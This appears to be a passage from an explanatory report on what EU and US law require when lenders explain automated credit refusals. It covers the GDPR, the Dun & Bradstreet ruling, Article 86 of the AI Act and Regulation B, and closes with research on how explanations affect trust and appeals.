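The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Where it allows such decisions, people can ask for a human to step in, give their point of view, and contest the result. Scholars have disputed whether people also have a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions one only in a recital, part of the introductory text. A separate article, on access to personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

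The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025, in a case about a phone contract. As *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts, an Austrian operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information, and the court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice. According to the Court of Justice's press release, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used.

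Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also reports from the release that it "could" be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, but that merely handing over an algorithm isn't concise or intelligible enough. A legal commentary from CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, adds that companies needn't disclose the complete algorithm but can't use trade secrets as a reason to disclose nothing.

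A counterfactual comes closest to the court's suggestion, though the court's word "could" makes it optional. A bare list of Shapley values probably falls short, because it doesn't describe a procedure and most applicants couldn't interpret it. It may also identify the wrong data, because conditional averaging can give a nonzero value to a feature the lender ignores. A lender could more easily defend values computed by marginal averaging if it stated the reference and explained the numbers in words.

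Even a readable model may need explaining to the people it affects. The loan rule's points table fits in a letter, but most applicants couldn't follow an additive model with dozens of curves. The model's owner would have to pick out and explain the parts that decided the case.

#### What legal experts thought

State and colleagues asked legal experts whether existing explanations comply with the GDPR. They trained a random forest on German credit data and used it to decide loan applications. The experts saw SHAP values, counterfactuals from DiCE and rules from LORE, and answered a questionnaire as if they were the bank's legal advisers. The researchers collected nine valid questionnaires and interviewed six experts.

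The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues couldn't conclude that any of the methods complies. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help customers exercise their rights, such as contesting the decision. This supports the distinction between showing how a score came about and giving someone grounds to object to it.

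Nine questionnaires are too few to show what lawyers in general believe, and experts playing a bank's adviser may see an explanation differently from the customer who receives it. State and colleagues also assumed that the bank gives its explanations voluntarily and doesn't manipulate them. They acknowledge that banks' and customers' interests can conflict, so this assumption favours the methods.

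### The right to explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including some in which a human takes part. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are among those covered. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

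An attribution might identify the main elements of a decision, but it can't describe the system's role, so the lender would also have to explain, for example, whether an officer reviewed the score and could have overruled it. Whether an attribution is "meaningful" is open to dispute. Günther and colleagues doubt that such explanations suit high-risk uses, but a lender could reply that Article 86 requires only the main elements of one decision.

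Formally, the right in Article 86 already applies. Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, a guide to the original Act, gives the start date as 2 August 2026. The EU made this date less clear in July 2026, when it amended the Act and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. However, Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates, and Article 86 is one of these.

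But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. According to the official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the kinds of system that Article 86 covers. Another amended article exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. Read literally, this exempts every credit-scoring system that private lenders use today. It also makes it harder to argue that credit-scoring systems already count as high-risk because they are on the Act's list, whether or not the classification rules have started to apply. A refused applicant may therefore be unable to rely on Article 86 until December 2027,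 or even after that if her lender keeps its old system.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have to give reasons for refusing credit whether or not they use AI. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify a refused consumer, normally within 30 days, and either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. The regulation's text, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires the principal reasons, and telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

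The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, fills in the details:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and can't leave out a principal one.
- More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.
- If one factor triggers automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor.
- The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence".

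Because of the last point, our applicant could get a lawful notice that lists only "default record" and "length of credit history". She could probably guess the direction of both, but she wouldn't learn that either change alone would be enough for approval. If a lender's score fell as income rose, as in model B, a notice that listed "income" could lead her to try to raise her income, which would lower her score. A monotonicity constraint would at least make the obvious guess correct.

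The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons, both similar to attributions. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who just passed, and the other with the average among all applicants. In the points system for the loan rule, she has 2 points for income and none for the other two features.

| Comparison | Income | Default record | History |
|---|---|---|---|
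| applicants with exactly 3 points | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| all applicants | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both methods select the default record and the history. The second row also contains the exact Shapley values of her points total, with the whole population as the reference, because the total is a plain sum. For scoring systems and other additive models, attribution is therefore equivalent to an accepted method.

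How this applies to a black box is open to argument. The commentary also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either of these two, but if a model doesn't score each factor separately, there are no such results to compare against. A lender can argue that Shapley values are the natural extension of the two methods. The applicant can reply that the reasons must be accurate, and that Shapley values may credit factors the model never used or rank a factor first even though changing it could not have altered the decision.

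The CFPB issued one circular about refusals based on complex algorithms, and another warning lenders that use AI not to choose reasons from a sample checklist unless they are the specific and accurate reasons for the refusal. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* mentions the first circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second. The bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The duty that the circulars explained still applies, because it is in the regulation.

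Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026, but its rules about giving applicants reasons stayed the same. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes. The most relevant here is the end of the "effects test", which let people challenge a neutral-looking lending rule because it affected different groups unequally. Applicants can still find out which factors counted against them, but they can no longer use that information to argue under Regulation B that a rule has an unequal effect.

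### Fewer appeals are not always better

In an experiment, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got an explanation of the process (how the AI worked), another got an explanation of the outcome (how the AI had reached its recommendation), and a third got no explanation. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a UCD Smurfit School press release, reports that confidence in the reliability of the process averaged 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal, also on a seven-point scale, averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of the process and 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome.

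The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to participants' feeling that the process was fair and, above all, respectful. That has some value of its own, since people who lose a case still deserve to know how the court decided it. But the participants were imagining a ruling, and people may not do what they say they would when their own money or freedom is at stake.

The fall in the intention to appeal is good only if the ruling was right. An explanation of how an AI works in general contains nothing about a person's own case, so it can't help them check the ruling. Yet it reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the explanation of the outcome did. This suggests people became less willing to appeal because they felt better treated, not because they had found good reasons for the decision.

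Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. Without an explanation, half of each group would appeal. If reviewers correct every error that reaches them, the lender could see any of these results.

| | Wrong refusals appealed | Correct refusals appealed | Appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no explanation | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| an explanation that reassures everyone | 40 | 360 | 10% |
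| an explanation that helps people spot errors | 80 | 320 | 20% |

Both explanations cut the number of appeals from 500 to 400. The reassuring one leaves ten more people with a wrong refusal, while the informative one gets thirty more refusals corrected. A lender that counts only appeals can't tell the two apart, so it has a reason to prefer whichever is cheaper and reveals less.

To tell them apart, researchers need decisions that they know to be right or wrong. They could plant errors in some applicants' records, assign explanations at random, and count how many of the wrong refusals applicants contest and get reversed. The Dublin experiment measured trust and intentions, and State and colleagues asked for legal opinions, so neither provides this evidence. The study should also include reviewers, because even a well-founded appeal may fail if the reviewer reads the same fluent justification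 as the applicant and finds it convincing.
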